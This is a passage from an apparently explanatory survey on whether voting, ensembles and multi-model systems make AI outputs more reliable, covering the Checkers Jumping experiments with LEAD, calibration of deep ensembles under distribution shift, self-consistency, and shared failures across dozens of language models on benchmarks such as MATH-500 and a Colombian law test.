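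They started to remove this condition in an experiment on multiplication. They had gpt-4.1-mini propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, vote on the proposals, solve the parts and vote again on how to combine them. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication still has a clear right answer at each stage, and a wrong split is easier to recognize there than in, say, a plan for a large piece of software.

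The second condition is that the right answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one on every step, not just on average. If the model is right 40% of the time on just one move out of a million, and makes the same error whenever it gets that move wrong, its chance of completing the whole task with k = 3 is at most 23%. Towers of Hanoi satisfied this condition unusually well. Every move follows one of two rules, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

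### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

A second puzzle did not meet that condition. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, in which n red pieces and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two groups. A piece can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one piece of the other colour. With n = 12, the solution takes only 168 moves, compared with more than a million for the Hanoi puzzle.

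As in MAKER, the prompt explained how to find a correct move, each call made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes to win. The models were almost never wrong on most moves. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, failed more than half the time on a few moves once the puzzle reached size 12, and GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with some moves at size 15. Extra votes on those moves tended to confirm the same wrong answer.

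The models' main difficulty was copying the board, which a system designer could easily have considered trivial. On the hardest moves Pushkin and Abbé examined, o4-mini chose the right move but often left one piece out of a long block of reds when it wrote out the new row. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. In a separate test with 32 votes per move, o4-mini did almost as badly when it was told the move and only had to write out the result.

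Pushkin and Abbé then compared single calls, voting and their own method, LEAD, which looks several moves ahead. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each method solved. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at a low reasoning setting.

| Model and puzzle size | Moves | Single calls | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
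| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2's results show that success on similar puzzles can be a poor guide to reliability. Voting solved every puzzle at size 14 and 96% at size 16, but none at size 15. An engineer who had tested only sizes 14 and 16 would reasonably have expected success at 15. The difference depended on whether a size happened to produce a position that the model consistently copied wrongly, not on the puzzle's length or general difficulty.

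The comparison does not test all of MAKER, because the voting system had no red-flagging. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging would catch errors the model makes consistently, which is reasonable in general, but many of the errors in this puzzle left the row too short or too long. In the Hanoi run, MAKER's program rejected any position with a missing or duplicated disk. A similar check that counted red and blue pieces would have rejected these rows, leaving the correct samples to win the vote. It would not have caught a row with the right number of pieces in the wrong order.

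### Looking several moves ahead

LEAD stands for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition. It begins each move with several independent one-move samples, as many as the puzzle's size. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. If they differ, it treats the move as potentially hard and does the following:

1. It asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position.
2. It asks for another eight moves starting one move earlier, and samples again until the part that overlaps with the moves already made agrees with them.
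3. It takes the prediction for the current move from each of these sequences as a vote.
4. It repeats the process until one answer leads by three.

Looking ahead can help because a mistake that seems harmless may lead to a contradiction later, prompting the model to revise it within the same response. Starting earlier also helps the vote in a way that more samples of the same prompt could not, because the model reaches the hard move in a different context. In one test on GPT-5.2's hardest move at size 15, the model was right half the time when the sequence started with that move, 74% of the time when the sequence started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

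The additional context in longer sequences made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, which is one reason to use them only when the first samples disagree. Plain voting also did better than LEAD with Qwen3 at size 14, which suggests that lookahead can do harm where voting already works. However, the smallest possible steps aren't always best. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make as many moves as it chose before starting a new call than when it was limited to one move per call.

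LEAD also needs its first samples to disagree before it looks ahead. At size 13, it draws 13 samples. If a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, all 13 will agree on it only about once in 800 attempts. If it makes the mistake 90% of the time, they will agree on it about a quarter of the time, and LEAD will accept the wrong answer. LEAD can't undo the mistake, because later sequences have to match the moves already made.

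The votes can also come from different models. Pushkin and Abbé compared where models made their errors at size 13, and found that the hard moves largely differed from model to model. The differences between models were much greater than those between repeated measurements of one model. A move that o4-mini gets wrong may therefore be easy for GPT-5.2, and a mixed vote might succeed where either model alone would fail. Pushkin and Abbé suggest such ensembles, but they never mixed models within a vote in their experiments. How models miscopy a row of checkers may also be a poor guide to how much their errors overlap on other questions.

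### Networks of agents as error-correcting codes

Both puzzles are simple chains in which each step depends on the one before. Many AI systems have a more complicated structure, with some agents proposing parts of a solution and others checking them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses these systems with mathematics from low-density parity-check codes, which recover messages when parts are lost in transmission.

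One approach represents a task as a large set of yes-or-no claims, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. Some agents judge individual claims, while others test whether a small group of claims holds together. If a group test passes, every claim in the group must be valid. If it fails and agents have already confirmed all but one of the claims, the remaining claim must be invalid. Agents can therefore fill in answers that others failed to give.

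Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik calculate how many claims a large network will leave unresolved when agents abstain, tests produce no result or messages get lost. They also identify stopping sets, small clusters of claims that stay unresolved no matter how many more rounds the agents run. Repetition doesn't help with the hard moves in Checkers Jumping either. In both cases, changing the structure can help, which for a stopping set means adding tests that connect it to other claims.

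The analysis assumes that every answer an agent gives is correct, so the only failures are missing answers. This assumption suits a proof checker that either verifies a step or runs out of time. The analysis does not cover correlated failures or confident mistakes, such as the rows that o4-mini repeatedly wrote with one piece missing.

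## Ensembles and repeated sampling under distribution shift

Voting can help on familiar inputs but stop helping when the inputs change, even if nobody chose the new ones to be difficult. Researchers studied this problem early on in image classifiers, because they could corrupt test photographs by measured amounts and record how much an ensemble still gained over a single network.

### Deep ensembles on corrupted photographs

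A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that usually share one design but train separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and processes the training examples in a different order, which is normally enough to make the networks' errors differ. To classify a photograph, the ensemble averages the probabilities that its networks assign to each possible label and picks the label with the highest average. A network that gives a label 95% therefore has more influence than one that gives it 51%.

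In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several methods that need less computation than ensembles. They used two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with 1,000. They made 80 damaged versions of each test set by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each.

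Accuracy fell for every method as the damage increased, but the ensembles stayed the most accurate. They were also much better calibrated. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy. Across the damaged versions of CIFAR-10, the median error was 12.7 points for a single network and 3.7 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, the medians were 10.2 and 3.2. The ensemble's confidence also became less reliable under heavy damage. Its 75th-percentile error on CIFAR-10 was 11.0 points, compared with 28.8 for the single network.

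Temperature scaling, which takes less compute than an ensemble, adjusts a trained network's confidence using a single number tuned on ordinary data. It cut the median error on CIFAR-10 to 4.9 points, close to the ensemble's, but the 75th percentile was 18.0, so the correction lost much of its value on unfamiliar images.

The ensemble was not better calibrated on every kind of data. In a test on advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of each advertisement's data with random values. The ensemble was better at ranking likely clicks above unlikely ones at most levels of randomization, but its median calibration error was 10.0 points, slightly worse than the single network's 9.7.

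Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol on CIFAR-10 in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, but with a different network and only the strongest level of corruption. They also tested BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources than a standard ensemble because its members share one set of weights and differ only by small adjustments to it. Disagreement in the table starts at zero, which means that all members give identical probabilities. The unrelated images are photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

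| | Single network | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 94.1% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy, strongest corruption | 55.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Calibration error, clean images | 3.4 points | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Calibration error, strongest corruption | 32.3 points | 20.6 points | 30.8 points |
| Disagreement, clean images | – | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Disagreement, strongest corruption | – | 0.176 | 0.008 |
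| Disagreement, unrelated images | – | 0.277 | 0.010 |

The deep ensemble removed about 19% of a single network's errors on clean images, but only 4% under the strongest corruption. The accuracy gain rose from 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points, but the number of errors grew more than sevenfold. Averaging therefore could not remove most of the new errors. The ensemble also remained badly overconfident, with a calibration error of more than 20 points.

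Artificial damage to images may not represent the changes a classifier meets in practice very well. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples and photographs from other places. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks whichever calibration method the researchers used. The best results came from ensembles whose members started as foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data.

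Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it after averaging often gave better calibration on familiar data. An engineer who compared the two only on familiar data could easily pick the one that does worse after a shift.

*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) cautions that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to settle on similar solutions, which limits the gain from combining them. The finding by Roschewitz and colleagues doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they drew their ensembles from classifiers built on four or five different foundation models.

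### One larger network as an alternative

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation of one, so a fair comparison would also give the single network more resources. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that performed equally well on familiar images. They used the Brier score (lower is better), the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. The ensemble and the large network both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way.

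The two approaches also helped on much the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much each approach improved over a single small network. The correlation between the improvements was 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the newer one, about what the researchers would expect from two ensembles of equal quality.

Abe and colleagues then tested whether ensembles do better on shifted images than their accuracy on familiar images predicts, as they would if redundancy gave special protection against shift. For single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles did no better than this relationship predicts when compared with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They had no special advantage in calibration error either, and mixing networks of different designs made no difference.

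Ovadia and colleagues had also tested whether size explained the ensemble's advantage. They enlarged their single networks by doubling the number of filters, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium or high levels of corruption. This result can be consistent with that of Abe and colleagues, who chose a large network that matched the ensemble on familiar images, because doubling a network's width may not produce such a match. Abe and colleagues claim that a good enough single network does as well as an ensemble, but acknowledge that training one isn't always straightforward.

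An ensemble is therefore a dependable way to get a better classifier, and a better classifier usually does better on shifted images too. The evidence doesn't support a further benefit from redundancy itself.

### Self-consistency and the most likely answer

Redundancy is easier to set up with language models, because one trained model can generate every vote. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning from the model and returns the most common final answer. Two chains count as agreeing if they end with the same answer, even if their reasoning differs.

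The number of samples a vote needs depends on how much more likely the right answer is than the most likely wrong answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, call this difference in probability Δ and prove that the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/Δ². With n samples, the right answer's expected lead is nΔ votes, while random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of n. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for a reliable vote. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, Δ is negative and a vote over many samples will probably fail.

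Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe voting as a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the answer the model gives most often. Extra samples make the system return that answer more reliably, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the leading wrong answer has probability p and the right answer has a lower probability q. The chance that a vote of b samples returns the right answer is then at most

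(1 − (√p − √q)²)^b

This bound shrinks exponentially as b grows. A similar bound applies to the chance of a wrong result when the right answer is the model's most likely one. Voting therefore removes the randomness of sampling but does not correct an error that is the model's most likely answer.

A shift in the inputs can turn the first situation into the second. Suppose that on a familiar kind of question, the right answer appears in 45% of samples and one wrong answer in 25%. After the shift, the right answer falls to 30% and the wrong one rises to 40%. In both cases, the other 30% of samples all differ from one another. The table shows how often each answer wins, with ties broken at random.

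| Samples in the vote | Right answer wins, before the shift | Right answer wins, after the shift | Leading wrong answer wins, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| 9 | 77% | 36% | 64% |
| 25 | 89% | 27% | 73% |
| 101 | 99% | 11% | 89% |

Voting over 101 samples raises accuracy by 54 percentage points before the shift but lowers it by 19 points afterwards, when the system gives the same wrong answer nearly nine times in ten. Voting over nine samples still raises accuracy slightly after the shift because it eliminates the scattered answers, but it increases the frequency of the leading wrong answer far more. A test with only nine samples would therefore show a modest benefit and not reveal that a larger vote lowers accuracy.

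Li and Long took nine samples per problem from gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A wrong answer received more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared in at least one sample but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems. On more than a fifth, it appeared in none of the samples. Each sample could contain at most 1,024 tokens, so the models might have done better with a higher limit.

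With Qwen2.5-7B, voting over nine samples was still measurably more accurate than using one, both on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With gpt-4.1-mini, the difference was too small to be statistically significant in Li and Long's test.

These results come from fixed sets of problems, so they don't show how the gain changes as questions become less familiar. For image classifiers, the comparison by Zamyatin and colleagues measures that change directly at its two extremes. For language models, the quantity to measure, according to Li and Long's analysis, is the share of questions on which a wrong answer is the most likely one. Average accuracy is not enough, because a shift that lowers the right answer from 80% of samples to 55% on every question barely affects a large vote. If the same average fall occurs because a wrong answer becomes the most likely one on some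 questions, the vote loses accuracy that drawing more samples can't recover.

### Reasoning outside the training distribution

Researchers rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't easily tell how unfamiliar a question is to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. The models received short strings of letters and applied two operations in sequence, writing out the result of each step. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

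The models got every chain completely right on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. They got 0.01% right on new combinations of the same two operations, and none right when a combination included an operation they had never trained on. In one test, they trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer. In another, they trained on the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They wrote the wrong steps every time but still reached the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

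Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to match the length seen in training. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the task.

Voting is poorly suited to correcting errors like these. A model that applies the nearest pattern from its training will probably do so on most samples, so most samples will then contain the same mistake. Fine-tuning on a few new examples helped much more, and the models quickly learned to handle unseen combinations when these examples made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This remedy is practical, but it works by making the inputs familiar, so someone must know in advance what they will be.

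The word "mirage" in the title overstates the evidence for language models in general. Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn them as separate parts that it can recombine. Training on a large variety of text may do more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their symbolic task may not capture the variety of natural language.

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about a similar problem. They study tasks where the model has trained on every kind of step but never on the whole sequence. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German could translate English into German by way of French. They prove that the expected error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the expected errors on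 the steps. The constant depends on the number of tokens in each step, but not on the number of steps.

The sum can still grow with each added step, as in the simple calculation of compounding errors. In the experiments, models trained with written steps could handle longer sequences and new combinations, while models trained without them could not. Writing down the current state at each step was crucial, as it was for the small transformers that tracked rotations.

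The two sets of results are compatible because the theorem requires the model to have trained on both the operations and the situations in which it will perform them. Zhao and colleagues' models had learned to move the first letter to the end, but had never trained on doing so twice in a row. Liang and colleagues extend their bound to cover such cases by adding a penalty for each step whose training examples differ from those the model encounters in use. A model can therefore succeed on a new task that takes a long chain of familiar steps, yet may fail on a short chain that includes one unfamiliar step.

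Robustness also depends on the format of a model's reasoning steps. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on planning routes across grids with lakes, varying the map size, the number of lakes and the distance to the goal. Reasoning steps that combined coordinates with descriptions gave good accuracy even under severe shifts. Sampling more chains in a poor format would not change the format, so a better format may help where voting cannot.

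### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote gives the wrong answer, disagreement among the voters can reveal that something is wrong. In an experiment with deep ensembles by Zamyatin and colleagues, disagreement was nearly five times as high on heavily corrupted photographs as on clean ones, and higher still on house numbers. The ensemble's outputs also separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images better than a single network's did. At a setting that correctly identified 95% of one group, the single network misclassified 32% of the other and the ensemble 20%.

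Disagreement among ensemble members does not always warn of errors. In BatchEnsemble, it rose only to 0.008 on corrupted images, although the model was wrong on 45% of them. Members that share almost all their weights cannot differ much, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Abe and colleagues doubt that disagreement adds much even in a proper deep ensemble. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the sum of its members' average uncertainty and the disagreement among them. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, but so was the members' own uncertainty. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, they found nearly the same amount of disagreement. Disagreement may still help detect shifted inputs, but in their tests it added little information about the shift beyond what the individual networks' probabilities already provided.

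Agreement among a language model's samples is good evidence that more samples won't change the result. Li and Long tested a lead-by-3 rule, like MAKER's, with a limit of nine samples. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B was as accurate with this rule as with a fixed vote of 17 samples, and used 21% as many tokens.

Agreement among samples is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the earlier example, the winning answer receives about 45% of 101 votes before the shift and about 40% afterwards. Each share varies randomly by around five percentage points, so nobody could reliably tell from the votes on a single question whether the shift had occurred. Yet the vote's accuracy falls from 99% to 11%. Disagreement can also be a false alarm, since before the shift more than half of the samples contradict an answer that is almost certainly right.

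Disagreement between samples works best as a warning when the model has no stable answer to an unfamiliar question, so its samples vary. It fails when the question resembles something from training so closely that the model makes the same mistake each time.

The most direct way to find consistent mistakes is to compare the system's answers with correct ones. Li and Long's method puts an upper limit on a voting system's error rate, but it requires labelled examples from the same distribution as the questions the system will receive. After a shift, the old examples no longer meet that requirement, so someone has to label new ones.

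## Sixty-seven language models answering the same questions

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples from that model usually repeat the mistake. A different model might not make it, which is the main reason for sending one question to several companies' models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calculates the most that such a system could gain and measures how often all its models fail together.

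### The co-failure ceiling

Besides taking a vote, a system can use a router, which picks one model to answer based on the question, or a cascade, which runs a cheap model first and a stronger one only if the first answer seems uncertain. In each case, the system returns an answer that one of its models gave.

That is enough to limit its accuracy. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions on which every member is wrong. On those questions there is no right answer to choose, so any method of choosing fails. On all the others, a perfect selector would find a right answer. The system therefore can't be right more often than 1 − β. If the best single model has accuracy a, the system can beat it by at most

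(1 − β) − a

Suppose that on 4% of questions, every model in the group is wrong. If the best model is right 90% of the time, the others can add at most 6 percentage points, and if it is right 95% of the time, they can add at most 1.

Chen suggests estimating this limit before building anything, by testing the models on questions with known answers and counting the questions they all miss. If the largest plausible gain is worth less than the extra calls cost, there is no need to train a router. A high limit is less informative, because the system still has to recognize the right answer when the models disagree. The limit doesn't apply when another model reads the answers and writes a new one, since the new answer could be right even if all the others were wrong.

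### Questions that every model missed

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models with downloadable weights. The main results come from 330 MATH-500 problems that all 67 models answered. The models wrote out their answers, and a program checked them.

All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2% of the total. With so few joint failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The table also shows smaller tests on competitive programming and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

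| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval | Best model right | Perfect selector right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond, written answers | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% | – | 87.3% |

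The two GPQA tests used the same science questions in different formats. With multiple choice, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of five language models judge the written answers, 10 of the 79 questions were missed by all 18 models. That count rises to 19 if all the judges must accept an answer and falls to 3 if one is enough.

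Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong on only about three questions in ten million. A ceiling near 100% on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that any model did more than guess, and a selector cannot identify which model guessed correctly.

A mistake in the answer key would also count as a joint failure. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems with a published solution that passed the grader. The MATH-500 figure is also limited because the pool left out "thinking" versions of models to keep the grading simple, which is probably why its best member reached only 83.6%.

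Stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, have appeared since this June 2026 study and may solve some of the 17 problems. Adding a model to a pool can lower the co-failure rate but never raise it. But a stronger model raises the accuracy that the combined system has to beat. The combined system can improve on the best model only on questions that the best model misses and another member gets right, and these usually become rarer as the best model improves.

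### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Engineers often judge whether models complement each other by the correlation between their errors, ρ. It is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and rises as they tend to fail on the same questions. For two models, this is enough to calculate how often both fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

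p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 1% of questions when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 3.3% when it is 0.26 and 4.2% when it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, using simple classifiers that label claims true or false based on a model's internal activity. Pairing across families instead of within one reduced the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, it increased the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also varied, and a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation.

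With three models, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all three fail. Chen proves this with an example, shown below for models A, B and C on four equally large groups of questions.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on group 1 | None | A, B and C |
| Wrong on group 2 | A and B | A |
| Wrong on group 3 | A and C | B |
| Wrong on group 4 | B and C | C |
| Each model's error rate | 50% | 50% |
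| Any given pair both wrong | 25% | 25% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Majority wrong | 75% | 25% |

In both pools, the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of exactly zero. No statistic calculated from pairs could distinguish the two pools, yet the co-failure rate is 0% in one and 25% in the other.

Voting is less accurate in the pool with the lower co-failure rate. In Pool 1, at least one model is always right, but the other two outvote it on three quarters of the questions. In Pool 2, the shared failures all fall on the same quarter of the questions, so the vote is right on the rest. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an exact formula for this effect. If D is the average share of questions that a pair misses together and F is the share that all three miss, a three-way vote is right with probability 1 − 3D + 2F. With D at 25%, that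 gives 25% for Pool 1 and 75% for Pool 2. When the co-failure rate is low, a perfect selector could therefore do well, but a vote may still do badly.

Chen tested how well pairwise correlations predict the co-failure rate of a large pool on MATH-500. The simplest prediction assumes that each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every model, with some random variation for each model. It gave a co-failure rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). A version that used the separate correlation of every pair gave 2.3%, still less than half the observed rate.

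There was no gap for pairs of models, but one appeared and grew as the number of models increased. A small core of questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. As models are added, the predicted co-failure rate keeps falling towards zero, but the real rate can't fall below the core's share of the questions.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap at 32 times. It used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores, which understates how strongly the hidden difficulty links the models. The corrected gap is much smaller and is based on 17 problems.

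Even under the more optimistic statistical model, adding language models to a vote can reduce errors only so far. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the error rate on yes-or-no questions as the number of language models grows without limit. By their formula, if each is right 90% of the time and the correlation in the hidden difficulty is 0.5, the vote still gets 3.5% of answers wrong.

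### Errors that accurate models share

The co-failure rate measures how often models are wrong together, but a vote also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do, using stored answers to multiple-choice questions. The answers came from 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, Stanford's leaderboard.

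For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions they had both missed. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against an expected 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these connections. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. In the most striking case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both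 missed.

The questions themselves may explain part of this pattern. Those that accurate models still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two strong models could then agree on a wrong answer without having learned it from the same source, though shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

Averaging numerical answers has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme errors. On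 two of the test sets, averaging 15 models barely reduced their bias, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models had no access to the internet or legal databases.

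A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. Individually, the models averaged 74.6%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised way of combining them can recover that knowledge. However, the figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

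The researchers attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but unequal ability must also have contributed. The two weakest models answered less than 60% of the questions correctly, yet each one's vote counted as much as Gemini's. When Gemini gets a question right, eight weaker models that give the same wrong answer are enough to outvote it.

Every model got the same five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest questions and found several causes for the errors. Some questions had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models chose a more concrete option. One included the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". Two asked about a 2014 resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, and another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data.

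The missing resolution and the recent ruling illustrate how distribution shift can make different models fail together. Adding more models that lack the same information doesn't help. Giving the models the relevant legal text might, and the researchers recommend doing so.

### Ensembles chosen for diversity

If models often share mistakes, an engineer can try to choose ones that don't. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to do this without labelled questions from the task. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how differently the models write.

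A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. Length and the mix of characters also affect the result. To remove those effects, Tieman and Markou scrambled each response, measured the scrambled texts in the same way and subtracted the part of the original difference that could be predicted from the scrambled texts. The remaining difference reflects how each model orders and structures its text.

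They then scored all 501,942 possible five-model ensembles and tested the 200 most diverse on ten benchmarks. An ensemble answered only if at least three members agreed, and otherwise abstained. The comparison ensembles had similarly accurate members. The last two columns show the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse, all ten benchmarks | Comparison, all ten benchmarks | Diverse, Humanity's Last Exam | Comparison, Humanity's Last Exam |
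|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Unanswered | 16.1 | 15.7 | 46.1 | 40.6 |

The diverse ensembles gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers on average, and fewer on each of the ten benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam accounts for about a third of the total reduction. On that benchmark, the diverse ensembles left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer right answers. This is still an improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

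On the other nine benchmarks, wrong answers fell by an average of 0.9 per 100, while the number of questions answered hardly changed. Abstention therefore explains the result on the hardest questions better than the results on these nine benchmarks. When Tieman and Markou required four members to agree, the diverse ensembles no longer gave fewer wrong answers than other ensembles that answered as often.

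The benefit is small, but it came from responses to unrelated prompts, so the method is useful when nobody has labelled examples of the questions a system will face. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is small partly because current models are not very diverse.

Even the diverse ensembles did worse than their best members. The best member of each, chosen on separate questions from the same benchmark, was right 84.7% of the time on average. The ensembles reached 78.1% when they returned the most common answer, and 72.4% when they required three members to agree.

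### Differences in accuracy between members

The results for diverse ensembles and for Colombian law are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Tieman and Markou showed that one ensemble can beat another whose members are equally capable. Manrique and colleagues compared an ensemble's vote with its strongest member, which is much harder to beat when the other members are weaker.

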